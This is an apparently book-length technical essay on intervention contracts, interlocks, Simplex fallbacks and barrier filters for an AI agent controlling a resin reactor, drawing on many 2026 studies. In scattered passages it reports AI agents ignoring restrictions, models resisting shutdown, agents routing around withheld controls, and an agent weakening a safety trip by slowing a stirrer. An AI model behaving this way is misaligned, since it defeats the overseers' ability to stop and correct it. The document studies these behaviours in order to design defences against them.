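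Waymo cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during a December power outage in San Francisco, according to Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, one at the substation where the outage began. Emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold to reach the company, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

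Two assumptions about the safe state were false: that a car waiting in a traffic lane harms nobody, and that help would arrive quickly. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a pause in a live lane, where a human driver would not stop, should not count as a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the safe state of an automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip. Help arrives quickly when cars get into difficulty separately, but a power cut affects them all at once.

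A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose remote staff can answer 15 requests a minute and the cars send 20. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 20 minutes to reach the front. Stopped cars can also block each other, which Smith observed in images from that day. If each car decides separately, the fleet cannot clear such a jam in the right order.

Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This sequenced, networked stop worked better than hundreds of separate ones. The company has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions with fewer requests to remote staff. This shortens the queue of requests but removes a check, so whether it makes the cars safer depends on how often remote staff used to correct them. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San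 Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations instead. Backup staff would help only if they could start within minutes and the mobile network still worked.

### A decision procedure

Each of these accidents corresponds to a check that engineers can make before choosing an intervention. For each kind of warning, they can proceed as follows:

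1. List the possible safe states. For each, write down how long it lasts if nobody does anything more, and which supplies it needs.
2. Follow the route to each state from every condition in which the warning could occur. Reject a route that increases the danger on the way, unless the engineers can show that the increase stays within a safe margin.
3. Write down what the equipment must know to choose correctly. If that information may be wrong, prefer the state that does least harm when it is.
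4. Assume that every similar machine stops at the same moment and that the people who should help are busy.
5. Remove the interventions that cannot take effect in the time available.
6. Compare the rest by the harm they do, including when the warning is false.
7. Name the next intervention, and the sign that the chosen one has failed or its safe state is about to end.

The sixth step matters because false warnings can greatly outnumber real ones. One British rail operator recorded 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Making a stop harder to use is a poor solution. Washington's transit authority kept its escalator stop buttons inconspicuous for fear of pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

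A simple calculation shows how to weigh the two kinds of harm. Let p be the probability that a warning is real, L the loss if nothing prevents the accident, c the cost of the intervention each time someone uses it, and s the probability that it works. The expected loss is then

c + p(1 − s)L.

Suppose an explosion at the reactor would cost €5 million. A controlled stop costs €1,000 in lost production and works 95% of the time, while the trip costs €30,000 for the ruined batch and works 99% of the time. Compared with doing nothing, the trip pays off only if at least one warning in about 165 is real. The controlled stop pays off if at least one in 4,750 is real, so operators can use it on much weaker evidence.

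If there is time for either the controlled stop or the trip, but not both, the trip is the better choice once p exceeds 14.5%. If there is time for both, starting with the controlled stop is cheaper at any value of p, provided that a failed stop does not also disable the trip. A controlled stop that slowed the stirrer would not meet this condition. These figures cover only property. Where the accident or the stop could injure someone, the plant's operator should compare injuries separately and not offset them against lost production.

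For the reactor, the procedure could lead to these choices:

| Warning | Intervention | The safe state lasts | If it fails or runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent behaves oddly, with the uncooled peak below 110 °C | Close the feed; a conventional controller runs the cooling and stirrer | Until the contents begin to set | Drain the vessel while the contents still flow |
| The uncooled peak passes 110 °C | Close the feed, with full cooling and stirring | As long as the cooling water and power last | Trip |
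| The cooling fails while the uncooled peak is above 110 °C | Trip at once | As long as the inhibitor stays effective | Clear the building |
| The temperature reaches 95 °C | Trip | As long as the inhibitor stays effective | Clear the building |

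## Writing down what an intervention guarantees, and under which conditions

The trip that injects inhibitor appears in three of the four rows of the reactor's plan, as the first response or as the backup. It works only while the stirrer turns fast enough, the inhibitor tank is full and the temperature sensor is accurate. Operators who know what the trip does but not the conditions it depends on may rely on it when it cannot work. An intervention contract records what the intervention does and the conditions under which it works. Its form comes from software and system design, where engineers call it an assume-guarantee contract.

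### Obligations on both sides

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains the idea with the example of a courier in Paris. The customer hands over a package of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but owes the customer nothing if the package weighs 8 kg.

In a program, the customer's part is the precondition and the courier's part is the postcondition. If the precondition was false, the fault is in the program that asked for the work, but if it was true and the result is still wrong, the fault is in the routine that did the work.

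Meyer adds a "No Hidden Clauses" rule, under which a customer who meets the listed conditions is entitled to the result and the supplier can't add another condition afterwards. If the reactor's engineers don't list compressed air for the inhibitor valve as a condition, a trip that fails for lack of air counts towards the trip's stated failure probability. Anything that could stop the trip from working therefore belongs either in the conditions or in that probability.

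Meyer also advises that only one side should check each condition, because duplicate checks complicate software. This is poor advice for a plant, where sensors wear out and a second sensor can reveal that the first has failed.

The timing also differs. A program can usually check a precondition immediately before it calls a routine. Meyer notes that this check is unreliable when several processors work at once, because a queue that had room during the check may be full by the time of the call. A reactor always has this problem. Checking the stirrer at the start of a batch doesn't guarantee its speed an hour later, so the condition has to hold for as long as the trip might be needed.

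### Replacing and combining contracts

In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) set out a general theory of contracts that also covers physical systems. They point out that designers constantly rely on unstated assumptions about parts that other people build. Projects often fail at the boundary between companies because a specification left out failure rates, conditions of use or interference through shared resources. Contracts make these assumptions explicit and assign each one to somebody.

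Formally, a contract is a pair (A, G). A is the set of behaviours in which the conditions hold, and G is the set in which the guarantee holds. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, checked the basic theory with a computer proof assistant. They distinguish two relations. A component *implements* the contract if everything it can do lies in

(not A) ∪ G.

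The component's surroundings *provide* the contract if everything they can do lies in A.

If the stirrer stops, a trip that relies on stirring still implements its contract, because the contract guarantees nothing outside the conditions A. But the plant no longer meets those conditions. A vessel can therefore explode even though every component in it met its own specification, so engineers have to check both that the trip implements its contract and that the plant meets A.

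Refinement determines when one component can safely replace another. Contract C₁ refines C₂ if

A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂,

where each G already includes every behaviour outside its own A. In plain terms, the replacement must need no more and deliver no less. Suppose the present trip needs a stirrer speed of 60 revolutions per minute (rpm) and takes 90 seconds. A new one that needs 40 rpm and takes 70 seconds refines it. One that takes 50 seconds but needs 80 rpm does not, because the plant may be running the stirrer at 60.

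Two contracts combine as follows:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (G₁ ∩ G₂).

When two components' contracts are combined, both guarantees hold, and the surroundings no longer have to supply what the components supply to each other. For example, the stirrer's motor drive might guarantee 60 rpm while it has power. Combining that contract with the trip's contract replaces the condition on the stirrer with a condition on the power supply. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the combination as the strongest contract that a system satisfies when each component meets its own.

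Some contracts do not combine usefully. Suppose another device's contract guarantees that it will stop the stirrer within five seconds if the shaft seal overheats. This is sensible by itself, but the trip needs the stirrer to be running. The two contracts therefore work together only in a plant where the seal never overheats during a reaction.

Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. The trip keeps the resin liquid as long as the stirrer turns, and the motor turns the stirrer as long as the resin is liquid. If the stirrer has stopped and the resin has set, neither contract has been broken. Engineers have to show that both conditions hold at the start and that each guarantee lasts long enough to support the other.

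Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed a version for machines that are first connected during use, such as a tractor and the implement it pulls. Their conditional safety certificates, published in 2013, list several guarantees of different strength. Each depends on what the other machine guarantees and on evidence gathered during operation. Engineers do the safety analysis beforehand, and the machines only determine which guarantees currently apply.

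### The reactor contract

An intervention contract has the following form:

*If the declared conditions A hold, intervention J brings the equipment into the safe set S within time T, without entering the harm set H, with probability at least 1 − ε, and leaves the effects R.*

Let x(t) be the state of the equipment t seconds after the demand begins, and τ the time at which it first reaches S. The probability part is then

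Pr(τ ≤ T, and x(t) is outside H for all t ≤ τ, given A and J) ≥ 1 − ε.

The harm set needs its own entry because reaching a safe state can be dangerous, as at Chernobyl. The number ε is a probability of failure on demand, counting only demands on which the conditions hold.

For the reactor's trip, the contract could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The temperature sensor reads 95 °C |
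| Declared conditions (A) | Stirrer at 60 rpm or more; inhibitor tank full; sensor within 2 °C of the true temperature; contents heating by no more than 4 °C a minute at 97 °C |
| When they must hold | From the start of the reaction until the inhibitor has spread |
| Intervention (J) | Close the feed and inject the inhibitor |
| Safe set (S) | Feed closed and temperature no longer rising, for at least 8 hours |
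| Harm set (H) | Above 110 °C and still reacting |
| Time (T) | 90 seconds from when the vessel reaches the trip temperature, including the sensor's delay |
| Failure on demand (ε) | At most 0.01 |
| Effects left (R) | Batch lost; inhibitor tank empty, so no trip until someone refills it |

The figures have to be consistent with each other. If the sensor reads 2 °C low, the trip acts at a true temperature of 97 °C. If the contents are then heating by 4 °C a minute, and that rate doubles with every 10 °C rise, they reach about 105 °C in the 90 seconds, which is 5 °C below the harm set.

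The limit on the heating rate is easy to forget. In the earlier example, when the agent opened the feed wide, the vessel was heating by about 2 °C a minute at 97 °C. If the cooling also failed, the vessel could heat much faster, and a trip that works in 90 seconds might be too late. The 0.01 figure is a target until tests support it.

### How the agent breaks it

At 13:00 the agent slows the stirrer to 12 rpm to save electricity. At 14:00 the contents reach 95 °C, and the trip closes the feed and injects the inhibitor within 30 seconds, as designed. In a turbulent vessel the mixing time is roughly inversely proportional to the stirrer speed, so inhibitor that spreads in 60 seconds at 60 rpm takes about 300 seconds at 12 rpm. The inhibitor therefore takes about 330 seconds to be injected and spread, but the vessel passes 110 °C after 300 seconds.

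The agent has broken none of its own limits, because none of them covered the stirrer.

A speed of 40 rpm would also break the contract, but it would probably not cause an accident, because the trip would take 120 seconds and, at the heating rate in this example, the vessel needs at least 240 seconds to heat from the trip temperature to 110 °C. When a declared condition is false, the guarantee no longer applies, and the outcome depends on the remaining margin.

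*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) studies the same problem in a simulated warehouse robot. The robot has to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 metres from a worker who crosses its path. A language model writes the program that sets the robot's speed and turning rate. The robot's perception software locates people accurately only while the robot turns slowly. A program can therefore meet the requirement given to the language model but turn the robot so fast that the software gets the worker's position wrong.

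Tests often miss broken assumptions like this. If the testers replace the perception software with an ideal stand-in that is accurate at any turning rate, they can't detect when the program turns too fast for the real software. Similarly, in a reactor simulator where the inhibitor always spreads in 60 seconds, even without stirring, an agent that stopped the stirrer would pass.

Damera and colleagues therefore calculate the missing component's requirement from the other contracts, using an operation called the quotient. If C₁ is the contract for the whole system and C₂ the contract for the parts that already exist, the quotient is

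C₁/C₂ = (A₁ ∩ G₂, (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (A₁ ∩ G₂)).

The new component may assume the system's conditions and its neighbours' guarantees. It must deliver the system's guarantee and keep its neighbours' assumptions true. At the reactor, the neighbour is the trip, which assumes that the stirrer runs at 60 rpm or more while the contents react, so the agent must keep it at that speed. The calculation cannot find an assumption that is missing from the trip's contract, but it turns every listed assumption into a duty for the agent and updates those duties when the trip changes.

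An agent may disregard a duty written into its instructions, as the agents in Li and colleagues' tests often did. The plant has two better ways to fix the problem.

One option is to prevent the agent from commanding the stirrer to run below 60 rpm. The motor drive enforces this minimum, and no account available to the agent can change it. This uses some extra electricity, and the stirrer can still slow down for other reasons, such as a worn motor.

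The second option is to guard the condition separately. The agent may request any speed, but a device outside its control enforces the minimum speed during a reaction and starts a backup motor if the speed drops. This covers more causes of low speed than the first option, although the device can fail too.

Suppose the stirrer is too slow on 5% of demands and the trip then always fails. The overall probability of failure is

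0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

about six times the figure in the contract. With a guard that misses one slow stirrer in a hundred, it falls to 0.0105.

The 5% has to be a share of demands, not of operating time. If the stirrer is slow only 1% of the time, but slow stirring causes half of all overheating, the condition is false on at least half of the demands. Using both repairs makes sense because removing the command deals with the most likely cause and the guard deals with the others.

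Damera and colleagues also have a useful rule for investigating failures, which is to count a failure against a component only if the component's assumptions held at every moment up to the failure. To apply this rule after an accident, investigators need a record of the stirrer speed, tank level and sensor comparison from before the demand, as well as a log of what the trip did.

### Which interventions are still feasible

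A contract covers one intervention. In *From Emergence to Reversibility* (November 2026), Han and Boyle considered whether the supervisor of a system that keeps learning still has any intervention that works.

Han and Boyle give the example of a group of AI agents that run deliveries. At first every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Later, some agents save approved routes for reuse, and others learn to repair broken communication links. The next time the supervisor withholds the routes, vehicles still enter the region on saved routes. Han and Boyle call such a restriction operable but ineffective. The reactor's trip is also ineffective when the stirrer is slow, although its valves still open on command.

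Let h be the history of the system, including what the agents have stored and whom they have authorised. Let 𝒥(h) be the set of interventions the supervisor is allowed and able to use. For each intervention J, the risk is the worst-case probability of a specified prohibited effect over a fixed period, taking into account the ways in which the agents might adapt. The service is the useful work that continues. With a risk ceiling ρ and a service floor u, the feasible set is

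F(h) = {J in 𝒥(h) : Risk(J) ≤ ρ and Service(J) ≥ u}.

The system preserves intervention if this set never becomes empty as the system changes. An intervention may leave the set as long as another has already replaced it. Suppose the plant's operators want to let the agent vary the stirrer speed. They could first install gas jets that spread the inhibitor without the stirrer, test them, and only then give the agent the command to change the speed. Han and Boyle call this a control handoff.

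Without a service floor, every system with an off switch would count as controllable, because a total shutdown meets any risk ceiling. For physical equipment, though, the floor can exclude the intervention people most need. If a site has only one reactor, tripping it ruins the batch and provides no service, so the trip fails any floor above zero. At a site with ten reactors, tripping one leaves 90% of production running. It seems best for a plant to apply the floor to its routine interventions and to require separately that at least one emergency intervention always meets the risk ceiling, however much production is lost.

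Han and Boyle also distinguish interventions that work from those that people have grounds to trust. An intervention is *effective* if it belongs to F(h) for the actual history h, and *justified* if it belongs to F(h′) for every history h′ compatible with the records.

Suppose the stirrer is turning at 80 rpm but its speed sensor has failed. The trip is effective but not justified, because the records would look the same if the stirrer had stopped. The definition also requires that the histories people consider include the true one. Suppose the log records the motor's speed, but the coupling between motor and shaft has broken, so the motor turns at 60 rpm while the stirrer stands still. Engineers who never considered a broken coupling would wrongly conclude that the trip was justified. A sensor on the shaft itself would prevent this mistake.

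Han and Boyle's proposed record for each intervention lists the effects it blocks, the adaptations it assumes, the evidence, the service to preserve and the events that require a new check. It lacks fields for a time limit and lasting physical effects, both of which an intervention contract needs. But the evidence and the recheck events are worth adding to the reactor's contract. A new resin recipe, a different stirrer blade or any software with access to the motor drive should trigger a new check. The proposal is a research agenda and has not yet been tested on a working system.

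### Contracts for layers and interfaces

Another 2026 proposal, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* by Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, divides an agent's safeguards into three layers. The first checks the plan against the user's intentions and the rules. The second checks whether the system is in surroundings that engineers have approved it for. The third controls the movement itself, for example by limiting speed and force.

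The paper's example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. The first layer rejects a plan that would take the robot into a bathroom with its cameras on. The second blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way and imposes a speed limit in a badly lit corridor. The third makes the robot wait when a resident steps in front of it.

Each layer has a contract, and its guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three hold with a probability of at least

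p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If each of three layers has a 0.99 probability of meeting its guarantee, the probability that all three do is at least 0.97, even if their failures are related. A more exact figure is the product of the probability that the first guarantee holds, the probability that the second holds given the first, and the probability that the third holds given both.

This calculation applies when every layer has to work. Backups need a different calculation because only one of them has to work. When a trip and an operator each fail on 1% of demands, both fail on 0.01% if their failures are independent, but on 1% if they always coincide. Related failures can therefore make the calculation for backups badly wrong, though they hardly affect the one for layers that all have to work.

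Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed, because the information they use becomes available at three different times. This is convincing for checking a plan in full, but an emergency trip should not depend on earlier layers. The reactor's trip should work whether or not an earlier layer understood the user's intentions, and none of its four conditions involves those intentions.

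*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues) proposes a contract for the interface between a slow AI model and the fast controller that moves a robot. The contract records how often each runs, how long a command remains valid, the limits on force and movement, and what triggers the fallback. It also specifies where the measurement of each delay starts and ends, and lists the longest observed delay separately from the upper bound that engineers can prove.

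Separating measured performance from guarantees matters because percentiles sound safer than they are. If a model makes ten decisions a second and meets its deadline 99% of the time, it misses one about every ten seconds. Yang and colleagues accept such a figure as a measure of performance, but not as a guarantee. Where safety depends on a deadline, they require either a proven limit on the model's response time or an independent fallback that works when the model is late. They also want a system to pass these tests, as well as succeed at its tasks, before release.

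*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies assume-guarantee contracts to whole sequences of an agent's actions. This approach is suited to limiting effects that accumulate over several actions, such as the buildup of unreacted material in the vessel.

The proposals apply to different parts of the system. An interface contract could ensure that the reactor's controller discards a feed command that is two minutes old. A layered contract could keep the agent from starting a recipe that the plant has not approved. Neither replaces the trip's contract, which has to hold even when the agent's commands are wrong despite being current and approved.

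### When a condition fails or nobody can observe it

Once a declared condition is false, the plant should stop relying on the trip before a demand occurs. The reactor needs the trip only while its contents could exceed 110 °C without cooling. The general response is therefore to bring the highest temperature they could reach without cooling below 110 °C and keep it there until the condition holds again.

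| Condition | How the plant checks it | If it is false or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stirrer at 60 rpm or more | Speed sensor on the shaft | Start the backup motor before an unmixed layer can form; close the feed |
| Inhibitor tank full | Level sensor | Do not start a batch; during one, close the feed and keep full cooling |
| Sensor within 2 °C | Comparison with a second sensor | Use the higher reading; close the feed |
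| Heating no faster than 4 °C a minute at 97 °C | Heating rate, projected to 97 °C | Trip at once, while there is still time |

After the feed closes, the vessel still depends on its cooling, for about 16 minutes in the earlier example. If the inhibitor tank turns out to be empty at the start of that period, nothing else protects the vessel. To avoid this, the plant can forbid the agent from raising the peak above 110 °C unless all four conditions have just passed their checks.

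A condition that nobody can observe should count as false, in line with ISO/IEC's rule that an uncertain state is an unsafe one. A broken sensor will therefore sometimes stop production. Han and Boyle suggest three responses to missing evidence: add monitoring, narrow the claim, or fall back on another, separately justified restriction. At the reactor, that could mean fitting a second speed sensor, relying on the trip only while someone watches the shaft, or closing the feed.

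Han and Boyle rightly exclude evidence from the agents under restriction, so the agent's report that the stirrer is running is not enough. They also argue that stopping needs less evidence than restarting. A single doubtful reading can justify closing the feed, but reopening it should require a working sensor and a new check of the stirrer.

Conditions can also fail by a small amount. In an ordinary contract, 59 rpm voids the guarantee as completely as a standstill. Bensalem and colleagues propose robust contracts, in which a small violation weakens the guarantee at most in proportion. They concede that this requires a way to measure the size of a violation, which nobody yet has for the meaning of an agent's plans. For a stirrer it is easy. With the mixing rule used above, the trip at N rpm takes about

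30 + 3,600/N seconds,

or 90 seconds at 60 rpm, 102 at 50, 120 at 40 and 150 at 30. At the fastest heating rate the contract allows, the vessel takes about 128 seconds to go from 97 °C to 110 °C. The contract could therefore offer a second, weaker guarantee of 120 seconds between 40 and 60 rpm, and none below 40. Schneider and Trapp's certificates use levels in much the same way. Someone would have to test each level, because the rule fails when the stirring becomes too slow for turbulence.

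### Do contracts only move the uncertainty?

A sceptic could say that a contract makes nothing safer, because it only moves the doubt from the guarantee into the assumptions. The arithmetic partly supports this. Whatever the contract says,

Pr(failure on a demand) ≤ Pr(A is false on that demand) + ε.

Engineers can lower the stated failure probability, ε, just by adding conditions to the contract. Suppose the trip fails on ten demands in a thousand, six of them because the inhibitor valve sticks. If the contract adds "the valve opens" to its conditions, ε falls from 0.01 to about 0.004, but the vessel is no safer. Every contract should therefore include an estimate of how often its conditions fail on demand, and a buyer comparing two trips should add that estimate to ε for each and compare the totals.

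Moving uncertainty is still useful if it ends up somewhere easier to check. A sensor can measure the speed of the stirrer's shaft, and a guard can keep it above 60 rpm whatever the agent decides, even though nobody can measure whether the agent will ever find a reason to slow it.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, take this approach furthest. In their system, an agent must supply a mathematical proof that each action respects the contract, and a separate program checks the proof before the action can go ahead. They prove that the agreed limits hold for any agent, including a malicious one. The remaining assumptions concern the checking program and the descriptions of the agent's tools, and someone is responsible for each assumption. Their main example is a travel agent with a budget of €2,000, where software can count every euro. A description of how inhibitor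 spreads through resin is only approximate, so the guarantee at the reactor would depend much more on whether that description was right.

The objection is hardest to answer for assumptions that nobody has written down. The reactor's contract relies on one about the resin's thickness. Resin thickens as it reacts, so stirring at 60 rpm may spread the inhibitor in 60 seconds early in the batch but not near the end. Filling in the contract's fields would not reveal this, but a chemist might notice it or a test late in a batch might show it. The engineers could then add a limit on thickness to the conditions.

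Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing an agreement cannot correct errors in its terms. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly treats contract specifications as records of assumptions, not as guarantees in themselves. It recommends AI models as drafting assistants, but not as authorities on whether the specifications are valid. An AI model could well suggest resin thickness as a missing condition, but somebody would still have to measure it. Until then, the overall failure probability is unknown, even if every test early in the batch confirms the 0.01.

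## Enforcing the limits outside the AI system

An engineer could quickly add the minimum stirrer speed to the agent's instructions, which would make the model less likely to set the stirrer too slow. But if the model still sent a command for 12 rpm, nothing between the model and the motor would block it.

Enforcing a limit means making it hold regardless of what the model outputs. A useful check is to imagine replacing the model with a program that sends random commands. A written instruction to keep a stirrer turning would have no effect on that program, but a motor drive with a fixed minimum speed would still keep the stirrer turning.

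On ControlBench, a May 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, add-on safeguards reduced the rate of ignored restrictions only from 63% to 58% or 59%. Some models also interfere with their own shutdown or keep working after being asked to stop (Schlatter, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, 2026; Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, *ShutdownMod*, 2026; Palisade Research, *Technical Report* on robots).

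Models built specifically for robots still need outside limits. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) rated 324 such models against 149 criteria for industrial use and found that even the best met only a fraction of them. They conclude that progress depends less on benchmark scores than on building safety and real-time performance into systems that people can audit.

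### Interlocks and safety instrumented systems

An interlock blocks an action until a stated condition holds, and the simplest interlocks are electrical circuits. Suppose the reactor's feed pipe has a shut-off valve as well as the control valve that the agent moves. A spring holds the shut-off valve closed, and it opens only while a current flows. Engineers can route this current through three contacts in a row. The industrial controller closes one contact when the batch needs feed, a speed switch on the stirrer shaft closes another at 60 rpm, and a temperature switch keeps the last one closed below 95 °C. Raw material then flows only if

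feed requested AND stirrer ≥ 60 rpm AND temperature < 95 °C.

The agent can stop the feed at any time, but no message it sends can start the feed while the stirrer is too slow. If the agent requests feed while the trip is closing the pipe, the circuit still shuts it. A power cut also shuts the pipe, because the spring that closes it needs no electricity.

This guarantee depends on accurate switches and on contacts that have not welded together. It also fails if someone leaves a bypass wire in place after maintenance. A wired circuit is suited only to simple thresholds. It can't easily calculate the uncooled peak, because that requires an estimate of the unreacted material.

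Where a failure could kill people, process plants normally use a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, controller and valves, which serve only to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. The reactor's trip is a small example. Under the international standard IEC 61511, engineers rate such functions by their probability of failure on demand. Safety integrity level 1 covers probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and level 2 covers 0.01 down to 0.001, so the trip's target of 0.01 is on the border between them.

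Many of these systems use three sensors and act when two of them cross the limit. A single faulty sensor then cannot prevent a necessary shutdown or ruin a batch by causing an unnecessary one. The agent may receive readings from the safety system, but the connection should be one-way, because a safety controller that accepts messages from the agent is no longer independent of the agent.

### A simple controller in reserve

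The trip ruins the batch, so the plant also needs a milder safeguard that acts earlier. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can. At the reactor, the simple controller might only close the feed, cool at full power and hold the stirrer at 60 rpm. The arrangement works as follows:

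1. The agent proposes a command.
2. A monitor calculates the worst state that the command could produce before the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the vessel safe from that state, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

The simple controller has to take over early because it needs time to act. Suppose the monitor checks every 30 seconds and the feed valve takes another 30 seconds to close. If the agent has opened the valve wide, the uncooled peak rises by 2 degrees in that minute. If the plant's estimate of the peak can also be 3 degrees too low, the simple controller has to take over when the estimate reaches 105 °C to keep the true peak from passing 110 °C.

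*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends Simplex because no check before deployment can guarantee that a learned system will encounter only situations its designers anticipated. Engineers still have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not the AI.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that the same safety bound can hold for any AI model, even a malicious one. A plant can therefore retrain or replace the model without repeating the safety argument. A worse model only makes the fallback take over more often and the plant perform less well. The proof requires a certified fallback and a gate that admits only commands from which the fallback can still recover. It also requires that the model have no other route to the equipment, such as a forgotten account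 that can load code into the industrial controller.

Engineers can calculate in advance which states the simple controller can recover from, but they have to allow for every condition the plant might encounter, so the simple controller sometimes takes over when it doesn't need to. Calculating these states during operation can use present conditions, but it takes computing time.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) analyses several backup controllers in advance, then uses the results during operation to quickly calculate the states from which they can recover. The paper tests this method in simulation and on a wheeled robot. The added delay averaged 0.0281 milliseconds and reached 4.13 milliseconds at its longest. Both figures fit comfortably within the 50-millisecond control period, but the tests do not prove that a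 longer delay cannot occur.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex either passes a command or takes the agent out of control. With a control barrier function, a filter can instead reduce a risky command just enough to make it safe. Engineers choose a function h of the plant's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

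dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h is large and the plant may approach the limit quickly. As h shrinks, the plant has to slow down, and at h = 0 it may go no further. If the inequality always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−γt), so a plant that starts in a safe state stays in one.

For the reactor, let P be the uncooled peak and h = 110 − P. Each kilogram of feed raises P by 0.4 degrees. Leaving out the cooling, which might fail, a feed of f kilograms a minute gives dh/dt = −0.4f. The inequality then becomes

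f ≤ γ(110 − P)/0.4.

With γ = 0.1 per minute, the limits are:

| Uncooled peak | Highest feed allowed |
|---|---|
| 90 °C | 5 kg a minute |
| 100 °C | 2.5 kg a minute |
| 108 °C | 0.5 kg a minute |
| 110 °C | None |

If the agent requests 4 kg a minute when the peak temperature is 100 °C, the filter reduces the rate to 2.5 kg a minute. It passes a request for 2 kg a minute unchanged.

The guarantee holds only if every safe state has an available command that satisfies the inequality. In this example, closing the feed always satisfies it. If the engineers had instead chosen h = 95 − T, where T is the temperature, and let the filter adjust the cooling, the inequality could require more cooling than the jacket can provide. The guarantee would then fail when the reaction was fastest.

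The filter also needs a good estimate of P. If the plant's records miss 10 kg of unreacted material, the true peak is 4 degrees higher than the calculated one, so the engineers would have to set the limit at 106 °C to stay below 110 °C. Each permitted flow should also expire after a short time. A feed of 5 kg a minute is acceptable at a peak of 90 °C, but if the filter's computer froze with the valve in that position, the peak would pass 110 °C after ten minutes.

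Du and Chan place safety filters of this kind between a language model and the equipment. They warn that more capable models often come with weaker formal assurances, and that proofs of stability for such systems are largely missing. Even a valid barrier function would not prove stability. It keeps the reactor below a limit but doesn't ensure that the temperature settles or that the resin is of good quality.

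### Rules for robots and checks on recovery plans

Interlocks, Simplex and barrier functions all need limits that a machine can check, but many safety rules exist only as sentences in manuals. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, June 2026) presents a way to convert such sentences into checks for laboratory robots. A language model translates each rule into a fixed form that lists the substances, the actions it covers, the condition to check and the response. A conventional program turns the form into a check that allows, changes or blocks a movement before the robot makes it, and no language model runs while the robot is moving. For example, the check for a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach stops the robot from pouring either one into a container that already holds the other.

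The researchers replayed 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. Without LabGuard's rules, the system caught 7 of the unsafe scenarios. With them it caught 41, and with rules that people had labelled by hand it caught 54. The remaining 16 needed kinds of check that the system does not have, such as tracking reactions that give off heat, so better translation could have raised the count from 41 to at most 54. A resin reactor would need the system to track such reactions.

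In the same paper, the share of simulated runs with an unsafe event fell from 39.5% with rules from an untuned translator to 23.8% with rules from the tuned version. The robots had guards in both cases, so the difference measures the effect of better translation rather than of adding guards.

In a separate pouring test, adding the guard raised the robot's success rate from 10% to 40% and cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. Most of the gain came from a filter on the robot's movements, which uses margins like those of a barrier function but lacks the mathematical guarantee. On ordinary tasks, the guard intervened in fewer than 0.5% of control steps and did not reduce success. All of these tests were in simulation, without real sensor noise or calibration errors.

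*From Detection to Action*, also from June 2026, applies fixed checks to whole recovery plans. After a simulation of the language model's plan, fixed rules compare the predicted result with the plant's interlocks and operating limits before any command reaches the equipment. If the model still has no acceptable plan after five retries, a fixed fallback takes over.

GPT-4.1-mini outperformed GPT-4o-mini on a simulated stirred reactor with three kinds of fault, as it had on the simulated mixing plant. It succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, compared with 23 for GPT-4o-mini. The difference was clearest when a cooling valve was stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable plan in all ten of those runs, typically after about two retries, while GPT-4o-mini found one in only four.

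A reactor run counted as a failure if it ended with the fallback, even if the plant stayed in operation. The figures therefore show how often these two old, small models were useful, but give little evidence of how often the checks would approve a harmful plan. The study assumes that the checking simulation represents the plant well, and the simulation can test a plan only against faults that engineers have already modelled.

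When the mixing plant had a worn pump, GPT-4o-mini switched on every device that the plan required, but 71 of its 184 activations were of devices that should have stayed off. The paper suggests letting the model activate only the devices in the chosen plan, which would block the others no matter how often the model requested them.

### Approval and waiting periods

Automatic checks cannot judge whether a new resin recipe is a good idea. If a command is irreversible but can wait, such as starting a batch or loading new control code, the plant can use a gate that holds it until a person approves or rejects it. Approval is unsuitable for closing the feed in an emergency, because the delay could cause harm.

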